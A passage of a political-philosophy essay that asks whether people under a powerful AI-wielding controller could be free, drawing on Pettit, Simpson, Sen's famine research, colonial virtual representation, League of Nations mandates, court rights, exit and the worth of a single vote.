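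Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could be free by this standard, because any group strong enough to restrain a government is also strong enough to oppress one person. If a kind master still dominates because his kindness might end, then kind neighbours dominate for the same reason. Simpson imagines an Indian village that used to attack Dalits, members of the lowest castes, for drawing water from the shared well. The villagers have sincerely rejected caste, and a Dalit now draws water without worrying. But only their convictions protect him, and those could change.

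Pettit replies that people who might combine against someone are not yet an agent with power over him. He compares an electorate to beach lifeguards who have a few fixed plans for emergencies. Voters likewise can replace a government, sue it or protest against it, but they have no way to decide together to persecute one person. Outsiders could have similarly limited power over a controller, such as the power to stop its AI but not to direct it. That would restrain the controller without creating a second one. But Simpson is right that such arrangements depend on many people behaving decently, so it is better to try to reduce domination than to abolish it.

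### If the lives go well

A sceptic can reply that people's welfare matters more than whether they have a vote. Lomarans under the generous controller live to 95 in comfort. With a vote and no controller, they might live to 68 on $3,000 a year. Very few parents of a sick child would choose the vote. The sceptic can add that a slave whose master really never turns cruel has lost nothing he would notice day to day.

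People can accept the trade willingly and still lose something by it, as those who sold themselves into slavery to feed their families did. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) counts exclusion from political life as a serious deprivation in itself. He also argues that people work out what they need partly through public debate, so a ruler who delivers everything they asked for last year may miss what they would have come to want. These losses are real, but they are hard to rank above 27 years of life.

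The more common answer is that good treatment won't last, because unaccountable power tends to turn bad. The strength of this answer depends on how often that happens. Suppose a controller that nobody can remove has a 2 percent chance of turning bad each year, and stays bad once it does. It then has a 64 percent chance of turning bad within 50 years. If people could replace a bad controller after five years on average, they would spend only about 9 percent of their time under one. But if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, even a controller that nobody can remove has only a 5 percent chance of turning bad in 50 years, and a Lomaran might reasonably take the money.

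Nobody knows how often a controller who can't be removed would treat people badly. Judging from past dictatorships may lead us to underestimate the risk, because those governments still needed workers and soldiers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which elites need neither, and so have no reason to maintain schools or pay people who have lost their jobs.

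### Famine and the vote

Amartya Sen's work on famine is the best-known evidence that accountability saves lives. Sen found no substantial famine in any independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argues that famines are easy to prevent, because a government can create paid work so that poor people can buy food. In his view, a government that faces elections and hostile newspapers can hardly avoid making the effort. The policies behind China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed nearly 30 million people, went uncorrected for three years, with no opposition party or free newspaper to attack them.

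The deaths under foreign rule are more relevant to outsiders. India's last great famine under British rule killed around three million people in Bengal in 1943, although Britain had a parliament and a critical press. When a million people died in Ireland's famine in the 1840s, Ireland had about 100 members in that parliament, although few Irish people could vote. A controlling state's elections may likewise protect its own citizens without protecting Lomara.

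Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, point to an exception in the Indian state of Bihar, where official death records for 1966 and 1967 suggest between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths. The national government was slow to help a state government it disliked, and most of the grain that eventually arrived was American aid. Plümper and Neumayer argue that even an elected government may gain by doing nothing, because relief raises taxes or food prices for everyone else. They think it is more likely to act when the victims are a large share of the population. Across 130 countries between 1972 and 2000, they found fewer famine deaths in democracies than in autocracies, but democracies still had some.

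Malawi had a free press and competing political institutions when famine struck in 2002. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, mainly blames the weak government's worsening relations with foreign donors when it badly needed their help. Having a vote helped Malawians less than it might have because some of the people whose decisions mattered were abroad.

Recent African data fit Sen's claim but don't settle it. The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* counts 22 famines, of which one happened in an electoral democracy and none in a liberal democracy. But Africa has had few liberal democracies. If we assume they made up 5 percent of the record, there would be about a one in three chance that none of the 22 famines happened in one, even if liberal democracy did nothing to prevent famine. Gamso's *Food Aid Shocks and Food Insecurity* (2024)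 examines sudden drops in food aid, using data from 110 countries between 2000 and 2020. Democracies coped better, according to his summary in ArcaMax.

Sen's claim therefore has exceptions, but the evidence supports a weaker version, that accountable governments prevent mass death more reliably, especially when the people in danger are numerous enough to affect an election. Lomarans would have about a quarter of one percent of a worldwide vote, and elections have protected such small minorities least. A free press may help even people without votes. In *Famine in the Dark*, de Waal finds that most famines, and especially the biggest, happen where censors hide them.

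### Substitutes for a vote

Britain tried to persuade its American colonists that they didn't need seats in Parliament. Early in 1765, shortly before the colonists were made subject to a stamp tax, the official Thomas Whately argued that Parliament represented them "virtually", just as it represented the great majority of people in Britain, who couldn't vote. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that voters and members of Parliament would object to a tax on a voteless man in Manchester for their own sake, because they would have to pay it too, but they wouldn't have to pay a tax on Americans. Parliament treated the colonists better when it repealed the tax in 1766, but it declared that it could still bind them "in all cases whatsoever", so they remained just as much in its power.

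Edmund Burke, the politician most closely associated with virtual representation, mocked the idea that it could extend to the American colonists. In 1792 he defended it as a bond of shared interests and sympathy between people and those who act for them without being elected by them. But he was arguing for giving Irish Catholics the vote, and he warned that virtual representation "cannot have a long or sure existence" without some actual representation to support it. By Dulany's test, Lomarans have virtual representation on risks that would kill insiders too, such as an AI that escapes control, but not on how to divide the money. Even on the shared risks, they could do nothing if the controller stopped caring.

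After the First World War, the League of Nations handed former German and Ottoman territories to countries such as Britain, France and South Africa, which were to govern them as a "sacred trust of civilisation". The governing countries sent yearly reports to a commission of experts in Geneva. Inhabitants could complain to the commission only through the government they were complaining about. The commission could not visit the territories or give orders.

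In 1922 South African aircraft bombed the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa who had rebelled over a tax on dogs, and the campaign killed about 100 of them. Members of the League of Nations commission that oversaw the territory criticised South Africa, but it kept control. In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South African rule there, ruling that neither country had a legal right of its own at stake. The inhabitants couldn't sue, because only states can bring cases to that court. The territory, now Namibia, became independent in 1990. Trusteeship brought some publicity and a standard for judging the rulers, but a trust is weak if the people it exists for cannot take the trustee to court.

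**Constitutional rights.** The controlling state could let outsiders sue in its own courts. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled that German intelligence agencies must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad, in a case brought partly by foreign journalists. The same year, the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no right to free speech under the American constitution. American courts protect foreigners in some cases, including prisoners at Guantánamo, but a Lomaran at home could expect little protection from them. A right like the German one is better than a mandate because the injured person can start the case. The court still relies on the controller's officials to obey it, and a government that defied a ruling in favour of foreigners might lose few votes at home.

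**An AI that represents everyone.** The controller could train its AI to give equal weight to the interests of every person on Earth. This would be virtual representation without most of the ignorance and self-interest of human representatives. The AI might have better information about the Lomaran fisherman's circumstances than any politician could, and it would have no relatives who could profit from its decisions.

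If the controller can retrain the AI, though, Lomarans again depend on a kindly master. They need a way to check the training and block changes, perhaps by holding part of the key that unlocks the system. Simpson notes that Pettit would accept a restraint inside an agent if it disabled the agent as a phobia does. An AI that was incapable of harming outsiders might meet that condition, but nobody yet knows how to prove that an AI has such a limit.

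Making the AI unchangeable would leave both insiders and outsiders under a system that nobody could correct. Giving everyone's interests equal weight doesn't guarantee Lomara anything either. If closing its fishing grounds slightly benefits eight billion people who eat fish, an AI that adds up everyone's interests may decide against Lomara every time. Outsiders would do better to use such an AI as an adviser and advocate, with people making the final decisions.

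The right to leave is the only one of these substitutes that people can use without asking a court or council for help. An unhappy Lomaran can move abroad, or Lomara can drop the controller's AI and buy from somebody else. Pettit wouldn't generally blame a state for everyone having to live under some state, since no single state decides that. A controller with worldwide reach would not have that excuse, because it would decide whether any alternative survived.

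Leaving also puts pressure on a ruler only if the ruler wants people to stay. A company with rivals may improve its service when Lomara threatens to go, but a controller that pays Lomara out of kindness would save money if Lomara left. Lomarans would then have a refuge but no influence over the controller, and the refuge might be very poor.

### One vote among eight billion

A vote has a weakness too, because one person's vote is very unlikely to decide anything. If everyone alive voted on a worldwide proposal, and any level of support between 40 and 60 percent were equally likely beforehand, the chance that one person's vote would decide the result would be about one in 1.6 billion. A Lomaran could vote in every such election of her life without affecting anything. An enforceable right not to have her home seized, or a second country willing to take her in, would do far more for her. Whatever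 the voting rule, Lomara as a whole would also be a tiny minority that larger countries could always outvote.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, has an answer to the first point. As Pettit describes his view, an equal vote is valuable because nobody else has more influence, so a person who loses a vote is not anyone's inferior. By that standard, a one in 1.6 billion chance is acceptable if everyone has the same chance. But Kolodny accepts that a system could pass his formal test of equality even if one minority lost again and again, so equal votes might give Lomarans respect without much protection.

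A single Lomaran's vote would have almost no influence, but outsiders' votes could have a large effect together. If the United States were the controller and everyone in the world could vote on what it did, outsiders would cast 96 percent of the votes. Together they could remove a council that cut off medicine to the poor, but they could also vote to take Lomara's copper. Lomarans would therefore want rights and a way out to protect them from other outsiders, as well as the vote to protect all outsiders from the controller.

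If an individual Lomaran had to choose between a vote and having rights and the freedom to leave, the rights and freedom to leave would probably serve them better, as long as several powers competed and some court could enforce its rulings. If the controller had no rivals, Lomarans would have nowhere to go, and the controller's own officials would decide whether to obey the court. Even a worldwide vote would fail if the controller could ignore the result. To enforce either an election result or a court ruling, Lomarans would need someone outside the controller who could physically stop its AI.
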